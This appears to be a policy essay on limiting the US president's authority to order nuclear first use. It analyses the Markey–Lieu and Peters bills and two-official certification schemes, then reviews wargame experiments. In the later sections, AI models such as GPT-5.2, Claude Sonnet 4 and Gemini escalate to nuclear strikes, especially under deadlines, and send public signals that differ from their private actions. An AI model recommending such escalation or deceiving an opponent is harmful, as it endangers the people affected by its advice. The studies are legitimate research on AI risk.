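Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, would expect officers in the Pentagon's war room to ask what was happening and bring in senior advisers if a president phoned with an order out of nowhere. He told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine them simply carrying out an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible. Greg Weaver, another former official she interviewed, worries more about a president who behaves erratically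 during a war, when it is much easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

Only officers at the war room and Strategic Command would know enough to object to a president's order to use nuclear weapons first. The crews in the missile bunkers would not know why the president had given the order, and the votes of two of the five crews in a squadron are enough to launch its missiles. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told the military to check any nuclear order with him or the secretary of state, although he had no legal authority to stop one.

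### The Markey–Lieu bill

The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, backed by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would ban spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless the strike is part of "a war declared by Congress that expressly authorizes such strike". The Senate bill (S. 192) and the House bill (H.R. 669) have the same operative text, which consists of one sentence setting out the ban and another defining a first-use strike.

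The funding ban replaced a more direct prohibition. The 2017 version, reproduced in Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear* (2017), said the president "may not use the Armed Forces" for such a strike. Control of spending is Congress's strongest power, but a funding ban is an odd barrier here because Congress has already paid for the missiles. The ban would matter mainly because officers who carried out the order would be breaking the law, so an officer in the war room could cite a statute when refusing. But the bill sets no penalty, and no court could rule before the missiles landed.

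The bill requires a declaration of war that expressly authorises the nuclear strike, so neither an ordinary declaration nor a resolution authorising force would be enough. Congress last declared war in 1942, and it approved later wars, such as those in Afghanistan and Iraq, with such resolutions.

It is unclear how specific Congress would have to be, since "such strike" could mean one particular attack or any nuclear attack in that war. Bruce Blair objected in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that a war might last for years before a president made an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons. The bill addresses this objection if Congress approves one strike at a time, but not if it approves them all at the start.

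The bill is also stricter than the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it quotes. The resolution lets a president send forces into hostilities on three grounds: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. For nuclear first use, the bill accepts only a declaration of war. If an enemy sank an American aircraft carrier with conventional missiles, the president could fight back immediately, but not with nuclear weapons.

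The bill defines a nuclear attack as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have both already confirmed to the president a nuclear strike on American territory or an ally. It takes its list of allies from an arms export law that names the NATO members, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, but not Taiwan. If China used a nuclear weapon against Taiwan alone, an American nuclear response would still need a vote in Congress.

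This definition depends on what two officials confirm, even if they are wrong. If both confirmed a false report of a nuclear explosion, a launch in response would not count as first use. If a real attack killed the chairman or cut him off, nuclear retaliation by the president would count as first use under a literal reading. The bill should name deputies who can give the confirmation.

It should also specify which enemies the president may strike. As written, once the two officials have confirmed a North Korean nuclear strike, a nuclear attack on any enemy would no longer count as first use.

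### Does launch on warning count as first use?

Suppose satellites and radars show 200 Russian missiles 15 minutes from impact, and nothing has exploded yet. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the president's authority to launch U.S. silo missiles without Congress would depend on the meaning of "nuclear strike", which the bill does not define.

If an attack counts as a nuclear strike only once a warhead explodes, the two officials would have nothing to confirm while the missiles were still in flight. Launching in response to a warning would then be first use, and Congress could not vote on it in 15 minutes, so the bill would abolish launch on warning without mentioning it.

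If a strike counts as beginning when the missiles take off, the officials could confirm it and the president could launch. But they would also have to be confident that the warheads were nuclear. That would be reasonable to infer from 200 intercontinental missiles, but much less so from one. Knight-Boyle points out that warning systems cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on a missile that can carry either.

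The wording fits the first reading better, because "there has been a nuclear strike against the United States" more naturally describes an attack that has landed. The bill's history also supports this reading. The 2017 version required the president to determine that the enemy "has first launched a nuclear strike", which could easily describe missiles in flight. The 2025 version drops the word "launched" and has the two officials make the determination instead.

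A launch on warning therefore probably counts as first use under the bill. But in an emergency, the president's lawyers would have good reason to read it the other way, and nobody could settle the matter in time. The sponsors should define a strike as a detonation if they want to end launch on warning, or write an exception for it if they don't.

### The Peters bill

U.S. Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (H.R. 3564) defines a nuclear attack as one or more detonations but makes an explicit exception for launch on warning.

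Before a first-use strike under this proposal, the secretary of defense would have to certify to five congressional leaders (the speaker of the House and the majority and minority leaders of both chambers) that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The military could not spend money on the strike without this certification, but the strike would not need Congress's approval.

The secretary must submit the certification "not more than 7 days before conducting such strike". This limits how old the certification may be but sets no minimum wait, so a secretary could comply by sending it one minute before the launch. If he sent it on a Monday and the president still hadn't acted by the Tuesday of the following week, the secretary would have to send another.

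*HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"*, from Rep. Scott Peters' office, overstates the bill's effect by describing it as giving Congress the means to check the president. Congressional leaders would receive a letter and could do little more than object. The secretary would be the real check because they could refuse to sign.

The certification requirement has three exceptions:

- a war that Congress has declared, even if the declaration does not mention nuclear weapons
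- a response to a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally
- a "launch-on-warning scenario"

The last exception is much too broad. It applies when US warning systems have detected even one missile, nuclear or not, that would land on US or allied territory. If North Korea fired a conventional missile at a South Korean airfield, the president could order a nuclear strike without any certification. A war against an ally is one of the most likely settings for American first use, and the exception would usually apply from the first day. Limiting it to missiles that both officials believe to be nuclear would help.

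### Requiring a second official to agree

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes a similar check by two officials. The secretary of defense would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Each could delegate this task. The requirement would not apply when the country was under enemy attack.

They worry that, under the present system, officers might carry out a reckless order or refuse one that the president had good reason to give. Certification would reduce both risks by giving officers a legal basis for resisting an uncertified order and less reason to doubt a certified one. A hacker would also find it harder to insert a false order.

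Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, object that the president could fire both officials and keep firing their replacements until somebody signed. They would instead require the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the speaker of the House, whom the president can't fire. Each would judge whether the president was mentally fit to give the order and whether the attack was lawful.

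Their rule would cover every use of nuclear weapons, including retaliation and launch on warning. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession so that the military can find the new president if the old one dies. Gronlund and colleagues argue that a government that trusts this system to transfer launch authority should also trust it to reach two more people. If the war room couldn't reach them in time, the decision would revert to the president and one other person, or to the president alone.

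That fallback answers Knight-Boyle's objection that requiring a second vote could leave the United States unable to respond if the other official were dead or out of contact. It doesn't help if the officials can reach each other but disagree. She also doubts that a veto over the president's use of the armed forces would survive a constitutional challenge.

The speaker's veto seems especially vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't override the executive branch except by passing a law, and a single member blocking a military order looks like an override without one. The attorney general avoids this problem but can be fired. The vice president might avoid both problems, as an elected member of the executive branch whom the president can't dismiss. But requiring only the vice president's agreement would be a weaker check,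 since presidents choose their running mates partly for loyalty.

Other nuclear powers already involve more people. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, many of them give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff, though the details are often unclear.

| Proposal | Who must act | Applies to launch on warning? | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
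| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress, by declaring war | Probably | The time Congress takes to vote |
| Peters bill | Secretary of defense | No | None |
| Betts and Waxman | Secretary of defense and attorney general, or their designees | No | None |
| Gronlund and colleagues | Next two in the line of succession | Yes, if the war room can reach them | None |

### More than fifty years of proposals

The idea predates its current sponsors. In 1972, Senator William Fulbright tried to prohibit a president from using nuclear weapons without a declaration of war, according to Whitlark (2019), who opposes such limits. Jeremy Stone, then head of the Federation of American Scientists, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 1984 that a president who used nuclear weapons first on his own authority would be acting unlawfully, because turning a conventional war into a nuclear one is a decision for Congress. Since a full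 vote might be too slow or too public, he proposed letting a committee of congressional leaders approve first use.

Stone's committee would be faster than Congress and could keep a secret, but it has the same constitutional problem as the speaker's veto, because a committee can't pass a law.

Markey and Lieu introduced the first version of their bill in 2016, while Barack Obama was president. It attracted far more attention the following year, when President Trump was exchanging threats with North Korea. On 14 November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reports. All three witnesses urged caution about changing the procedures.

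One of them, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon, was asked whether any policy could limit the president without weakening deterrence. He replied that "hard cases make bad law". The committee's Republican chairman, Bob Corker, had warned that Trump's language might lead to a world war, but told reporters after the hearing that he did "not see a legislative solution today", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

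The sponsors have reintroduced the bill several times since. In 2025, Markey also drafted it as a U.S. Senate amendment to the annual defence bill. It did not become law, and the Congressional Research Service still describes the law of armed conflict as the only legal constraint on first use.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors at the time | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 192 | 22 January 2025 | 7 | Senate Foreign Relations |
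| H.R. 669 | 23 January 2025 | 17 | House Foreign Affairs, House Armed Services |
| H.R. 3564 | 21 May 2025 | 3 | House Foreign Affairs, House Armed Services |

PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, an unofficial tracker, still listed the Peters bill as in committee in September 2026. In early December, there was no sign that any of the three bills had advanced. They lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

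Judging by its title, a newer bill, H.R. 8902, would direct the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Other bills would make it official policy not to use nuclear weapons first. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher thinks the bills limiting a first strike are unlikely to advance in the current political climate, although 61% of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

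### Declaring war and commanding the forces

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Markey and Lieu argue that a nuclear first strike would be a major act of war, so a president who ordered one without a declaration would be making a decision that belongs to Congress. Their opponents reply that choosing weapons is part of commanding the forces.

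The case for requiring congressional approval is very good when the country is at peace, because a nuclear strike would start a war. It is weaker once Congress has declared war, because the president can argue that a nuclear strike is one more decision about how to fight it. Knight-Boyle sees a serious constitutional problem in limiting the president's choices at that point. Stone's answer, that nuclear use turns the conflict into a different war, is reasonable, but no court has endorsed it.

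A strike to prevent an imminent nuclear attack is also a hard case for the argument that Congress must approve first use. The Constitutional Convention changed Congress's power from "make war" to "declare war" partly so that the president could repel sudden attacks. A president could argue that repelling an attack includes striking before it begins.

The funding ban strengthens Congress's position. In 1973, Congress cut off money for American combat in Indochina after 15 August, and President Nixon complied. The Congressional Research Service (2017) thinks Congress could probably end the production of nuclear weapons by cutting funding. Its power to limit weapons already in the arsenal is more doubtful, because such limits raise the general dispute over war powers, which William Rehnquist, later chief justice, called "the most difficult area of all of the Constitution".

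Betts and Waxman try to avoid the dispute by having the attorney general decide whether each order is legal, so Congress wouldn't have to define when a president may act alone. They defend certification as a way to ensure that the military carries out the president's real commands. That argument is persuasive for confirming that an order is authentic, but less persuasive for the attorney general's role, because a subordinate who can block an authentic order has a veto.

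### How quickly Congress can vote

The most common practical objection is that Congress is too slow. Its record depends mostly on how far members agree.

| Decision | Time to the final vote | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| War on Japan, December 1941 | About a day after the attack | 82–0 | 388–1 |
| Force after the September 2001 attacks | Three days after the attacks | 98–0 | 420–1 |
| Force against Iraq, January 1991 | Four days after the president's request | 52–47 | 250–183 |
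| Force against Iraq, October 2002 | About three weeks after the president's draft | 77–23 | 296–133 |

On 8 December 1941, both chambers of Congress voted to declare war within about an hour of the start of President Roosevelt's speech requesting it. He signed the declaration that afternoon, roughly 27 hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor. In 2001, President George W. Bush signed the resolution authorizing force on 18 September, a week after the September 11 attacks. Only the 1941 vote was a declaration of war, so the other three would not have satisfied the Markey–Lieu bill even if they had mentioned nuclear weapons.

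The two fast votes came after attacks on American soil, when almost nobody in Congress objected. A request to use nuclear weapons first would probably divide members more than either vote on Iraq. It might also come during a recess or face a filibuster in the Senate. Approval therefore seems more likely to take a few days than a few hours. The sponsors could shorten this by guaranteeing a vote within, say, 24 hours of a president's request, but their bill contains no such deadline.

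The delay a vote causes can be useful. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the White House asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Over three days, Congress narrowed this to force against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them. A vote can also change whether the country acts at all, which a countdown on a reviewer's screen rarely does by itself.

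Several kinds of nuclear first use leave enough time for Congress to decide whether to approve them. The periods below are rough, and the estimate for destroying missiles comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses study.

| Reason for first use | Time available | Could Congress vote first? |
|---|---|---|
| A planned attack with no crisis under way | No limit | Yes |
| Avoiding defeat in a conventional war | Days or weeks | Usually |
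| Answering a chemical or biological attack | Days, partly because investigators must identify the attacker | Usually |
| Destroying missiles about to be fired | Minutes to hours, often unclear | Rarely |
| Launch on warning, if it counts as first use | Minutes | No |

The speed objection is therefore weak for most decisions about first use but decisive for launch on warning. Early in a crisis, Congress could also authorise a nuclear strike that the president could order only if certain events occurred. That would save time, but members would be approving a strike without knowing the circumstances in which the president would order it.

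### Allies and secrecy

The United States has promised to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Dumbacher notes that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain committed to using its own against an adversary that inflicts extreme damage. If Russia overran Estonia with conventional forces, the Estonians might doubt that Congress would vote for a nuclear strike on their behalf. Some allies might then consider building their own nuclear weapons.

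The Markey–Lieu bill would preserve part of the US promise to defend its allies, because the president could still respond to a confirmed nuclear strike on a listed ally without Congress's approval. The bill would weaken the threat to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional, chemical or biological attack. It is hard to judge by how much, since allies already have to wonder whether any president would risk New York to defend Tallinn.

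Allies have also sometimes objected to a president being able to act alone. In December 1950, after Truman had spoken of "active consideration" of nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation, which Truman refused. By 1962, NATO had agreed guidelines under which the United States and Britain intended to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, "if time permits". According to Knight-Boyle, presidents have consistently refused any agreement that would limit their freedom to act. An American law requiring a congressional vote would give allies more warning than they have now, but it would not give them a vote.

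William Perry, a former defense secretary who endorsed the 2017 bill, said he could not imagine a situation where he would recommend a nuclear first strike, according to the Council for a Livable World. If he is right, requiring a vote would rarely prevent a useful strike. But the threat of a first strike may deter some attacks even if carrying it out would be a mistake, and a law that made the threat less believable would weaken that deterrence.

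A better objection is that 535 members could hardly keep a nuclear vote secret for days, even if Congress met behind closed doors. Publicity may help if the aim is to make an invading army stop, since the debate itself is a warning. But if the aim is to destroy an enemy's missiles, the debate would prompt the enemy to move or fire them.

### Missiles about to be fired

Suppose American intelligence concludes that North Korea is about to launch nuclear missiles at the United States. A nuclear strike to destroy the missiles before launch would count as first use under both bills. Congress would be too slow to approve it, and waiting for the launch could mean relying on missile defences that may not work.

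The strike would be valuable only if the warning was right. In a simple case with invented numbers, North Korea has 20 missiles, a nuclear strike would have a 90% chance of destroying each one, and North Korea would certainly fire any that survived. After a strike, the United States would face two missiles on average. If it held back, the average would be 20 multiplied by the chance that North Korea intends to attack.

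Suppose North Korea would fire 20 missiles at the United States if a warning of an attack is correct, and an average of two if the United States strikes first. If the warning has a 50% chance of being correct, waiting for Congress would be terrible, because North Korea would fire an average of ten missiles. At 5%, waiting would lead to an average of one, so a strike would double the number fired at the United States and kill many people in North Korea. At 10%, the average is the same whether the president strikes or waits. A president who counted only American losses might therefore strike on evidence that was probably wrong, so he needs someone to challenge the intelligence even if there is no time for a vote.

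The benefit may be smaller than these numbers suggest. A mobile launcher that drives away at 40 kilometres an hour during an American missile's 30-minute flight ends up 20 kilometres away, well outside the area one warhead would destroy. Neither bill would stop the president from attacking the launchers with conventional weapons, which can often destroy them if he knows where they are.

If the law required a vote even when enemy missiles were about to be launched, a president who obeyed it would risk losing a city while waiting for Congress, so he would probably break it. An exception for any attack the president considers imminent would be no better, because he could claim it whenever he liked. A workable compromise would require a vote for slower decisions but let two officials certify a strike on missiles they both believe are about to be launched. Certification would take minutes and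 preserve secrecy, but it would restrain the president only if the officials were willing to refuse, and he could still dismiss them.

### If AI helps to prepare the strike

None of the 2025 bills mentions AI. Under them, a first strike would need the same declaration or certification whether officers or software had planned it, so an AI recommendation could not shorten the wait. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 commitment by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, expects AI to be used for nuclear planning, combining intelligence data and early warning. She thinks the main danger is that AI will feed false information into the system.

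A vote in Congress would offer limited protection against that, because members would probably see the same intelligence as the president and have fewer ways to check it. The Peters bill also waives the certification once early warning systems "have detected" a missile heading for the United States or an ally. If software mistook a harmless track for a missile, the president could skip the certification just when someone should be questioning the warning. Requiring detection by two independent kinds of sensor before the exception applied would reduce that risk.

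## Experiments on deadlines, delay and escalation

The case for a waiting period rests on the assumption that a later decision will be better. This is plausible when new information arrives during the wait, such as a report from a second radar. It is less clear whether time alone makes anyone more restrained, and nobody appears to have tested a compulsory wait on an AI system in a simulated war. In the closest experiments, researchers gave AI models a deadline, told them to reflect before acting, or made people wait before answering an unfair offer.

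### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 described actions that Payne scored on a scale hidden from the models.

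| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a minimal one |
| 0 | Return to the starting position |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling, such as an alert |
| 450 | Use of tactical nuclear weapons |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign |
| 850 | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning |
| 1,000 | Full strategic nuclear war |

Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The scenarios given to the models in the other 12 stated that the crisis would end on a particular turn. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game, while Claude escalated about as far in both.

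| | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median peak score | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: median peak score | About 850 | About 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini had predicted a large conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened.

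No model ever chose a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

### How far to trust the result

The sample is small. GPT-5.2 took part 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, and six of those were open-ended. The 17% is therefore one case out of six, compared with eight out of eight with a deadline. If the nine cases had fallen at random among the 14, they would have split this unevenly only about 0.3% of the time. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though two sides of the same game are hardly independent.

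A bigger problem is that Payne tied each deadline to a particular scenario, and the scenarios differed in other ways. GPT-5.2's open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while several of its deadline games concerned the fall of a regime or fear of a first strike. A leader about to lose power has a reason to gamble even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, but thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios suggests the deadline was the cause. He would need to run the same crisis with and without a deadline to be sure.

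Other evidence suggests that the stakes matter even without a deadline. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises to eight models, including GPT-5.2. In some versions, they added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. With these additions and no deadline, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often. The change in Payne's games was far larger, so the stakes may explain only part of it, but the effect here may also be smaller because a crisis cannot build over a single question.

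Both of the full nuclear wars on GPT-5.2's record were caused by simulated accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action in Payne's simulation with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning in one game and the expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000, the value for full nuclear war. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war. This makes GPT-5.2's record only a little better, because the expanded nuclear campaign it chose would still be a catastrophe.

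OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

### When only the end date changes

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, did assign the end date separately, though in a much simpler game. In each round, two copies of a model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Each model's best outcome was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

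Each game lasted at most ten rounds, but only some of the players knew this. Maxim Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, 20 with each of four models.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Players do not know when the game ends | 65% |
| Players know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Unknown end, but players can send public messages | 42.5% |

Anthropic's Sonnet model never attacked when the end of the game was unknown, but all 20 of its games ended in war when the end was known. Game theory explains this result: in round ten, the last round, there is no future cooperation left to protect, so both sides should attack. Restraint in round nine then achieves nothing, because the attack is coming anyway, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Consistent with this, three quarters of the wars in games with a known end began in the first round.

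The models often wrote this argument out in full, so they may have been applying a textbook answer learned in training. People in laboratory versions of such games often cooperate until shortly before the end. The result therefore supports Payne's finding that end dates affect how AI models behave, but it is weak evidence about how a general would behave.

The results of Chupilkin's and Payne's experiments also make it hard to label a model simply as aggressive or restrained. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its 80 games in Chupilkin's experiment. At most three were peaceful, so at least 17 of the 20 games with an unknown end must have led to war. But in Payne's open-ended games, its successor GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time it faced another model.

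### A date of defeat and a waiting period

In Payne's games, the deadline was the turn on which a losing side's defeat became final. The models went through the same stages on every turn, so the deadline did not shorten the time for each decision. The study therefore tested what happens when a player is about to run out of chances, and it provides little evidence about the effect of having longer to think.

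A waiting period that applies to only one side could make escalation more likely, because it would delay that side's actions without postponing the defeat it faces. If the crisis ends on turn 20 and every escalatory action has to wait two turns, the losing side must propose one by turn 18 for it to be of use. It would have to gamble earlier, with less information, while its opponent continued to act.

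Similarly, under launch on warning, a rule that forbids a president to fire before minute 20 does not reduce the pressure on him if he expects to lose the silo missiles at minute 27. Payne's results are limited, but they favour forces that would survive an attack over a waiting period that leaves the deadline in place.

Suppose a military tests an AI adviser in exercises with no time limit, and it recommends restraint every time. If it works like GPT-5.2, its advice could change completely once an officer tells it that the decision window closes in ten minutes. Testers should run the same crisis with several deadlines and with none. They should also check whether telling the model about a waiting period changes its advice, since it may treat the reviewer's countdown as a deadline.

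AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* responds to Payne's study by arguing that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on nuclear war. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing this. But an AI adviser that leans towards escalation can still do harm when a frightened president has a few minutes to read its recommendation.

### Does reflection make AI models more restrained?

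For an AI model, more time mostly means more computation, such as writing out its reasoning before it answers. Research on this grew out of two wargame studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play eight fictional nations in a two-week crisis. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

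*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) used Rivera's wargame to test whether simple instructions could reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter chose a small model, Mistral-7B, because it had little safety training and should be hard to restrain. In the game, each of eight nations could choose from 27 kinds of action every day for 14 days. Actions scored from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. They ran each version ten times.

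| Change to the wargame | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Fewer than 50 words of advice from research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

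The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always chooses the most likely word, which makes sudden wild moves rarer.

Both reflection instructions asked the model for up to 250 words of private thoughts before it acted, but the one about de-escalation cut the score twice as much as the other. What the model was told to think about mattered at least as much as stopping to think. The same is probably true of human reviewers, which is another reason to give them specific checks rather than a set number of seconds to wait.

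In Payne's games, too, extensive reflection did not produce restraint when the aim was to win. The models produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words per side per turn, and still used nuclear weapons in almost every game. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

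Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their study is too limited to support this. It tested one small model and started from a peaceful situation. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but there were only about six across all ten runs without it. Escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version shown, though by the last day it was about 40% lower with the best instruction. The wargame also did not measure whether nations achieved their goals. A model that never escalates may give way, and GPT-5.2's record in open-ended games shows how an opponent can exploit that.

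A more modest use of extra computation is to help a model decide when to hand a decision to a person, or "escalate". *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied this choice in automated decision-making. Models differed widely and unpredictably in how readily they escalated. When they reasoned at length and were also told how bad each kind of mistake would be, their choices came close to the best possible. The tests covered only yes-or-no predictions, but the finding suggests that a military model should be told how bad a false positive would be before it decides whether to consult an officer.

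A waiting period also leaves time to ask the model the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each of their questions five times, with the possible answers in random order. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a recommendation changes between runs, there is good reason not to act on it yet, and a computer can check for this in seconds.

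Agreement is much less reassuring, because five identical answers from one model are not independent checks. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

### Cooling off in bargaining

Many experiments on how delay affects people's decisions use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer is somewhat like retaliation, because it costs the responder money and punishes the proposer. The responder learns nothing new while waiting, so any effect of the delay must come from calming down or thinking again.

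The results conflict:

- Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) delayed the answer by about ten minutes. Without the delay, fewer than 20% of responders accepted low offers. With it, 60% to 80% did.
- Ronald Bosman, Joep Sonnemans and Marcel Zeelenberg (2001) made responders wait for an hour and found no effect on rejections.
- Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz (2015) tested a 24-hour wait in a large online experiment. Rejections fell when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing ordinary amounts of cash.

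Longer waits did not reliably work better, since ten minutes had a large effect and an hour had none. The lottery result is somewhat encouraging for high-stakes decisions, because people seemed more willing to overlook an insult when a lot of money was at risk. But this is only one experiment, and its stakes were far lower than the loss of a city.

Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauß (2003) found that responders with very little time rejected more offers at first, but the difference disappeared as they repeated the game. This suggests that practice can replace some of the benefit of extra time, which would be a reason to hold regular exercises for officers and presidents.

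The closest test of a five-second minimum is a study published in 2017, in which 21 laboratories tried to repeat an earlier experiment on cooperation. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds how much money to put into a shared pot, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. On average, the two groups gave about the same amount. Many in the first group failed to answer in time, which weakens the comparison, but the result gives no reason to expect a few seconds of enforced delay to make people more cooperative.

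These results are consistent with the driving experiments, in which people understood a traffic scene better after a longer look. The drivers were still taking in information, while the bargainers already had all of it. Waiting seems to be a much more reliable way to learn something than to calm down.

### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear alarm. *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, reports that they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021.

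The participant plays the US president and learns that nuclear missiles seem to be on their way. The participant has 15 minutes to choose between retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's institute, IFSH. Fifteen minutes is about twice as long as Blair's timeline allows for deliberation, although it may include the briefing.

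Kütt told *The Guardian*, in a report reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most participants chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". He was describing the participants up to that point and gave no percentages. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and says the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the participants' actions and of interviews with them afterwards.

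These results show that people will order a nuclear strike under pressure before any missile has landed, but not whether the pressure caused them to do so, because the accounts say that every participant had 15 minutes. Participants with an hour might have chosen the same strikes. A better test would randomly assign participants 15 minutes or an hour and give new information to only half of each group. Researchers could then separate the effect of having more time from the effect of learning more.

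A later survey experiment by Weiner found a simpler way to increase restraint, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. One group chose from a list of nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while another group's list also included "don't launch." More people declined to launch when they saw that option, apparently because many in the first group didn't think of refusing, although they could have. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

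Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found that adding a worse option can have the opposite effect. They asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save US troops. When participants could choose between no strike, a strike killing 100,000 civilians and one killing two million, more of them chose the smaller strike than when it was the only nuclear option, because it looked moderate beside the larger one.

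The screen that a reviewer sees during a waiting period could therefore matter more than an extra minute to decide. "Do not strike" should appear beside the other choices, in the same size and with as much supporting detail, so that the reviewer does not have to look for a cancel button. Drafters could easily add this requirement to a rule, even for decisions that leave no time to wait.

### From students to commanders

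Students in a bargaining experiment risk only a few dollars, whereas a commander has trained for the decision, works with a staff and lawyers, and may face an inquiry afterwards. Training could make a commander less prone to panic but also quicker to follow a standard response.

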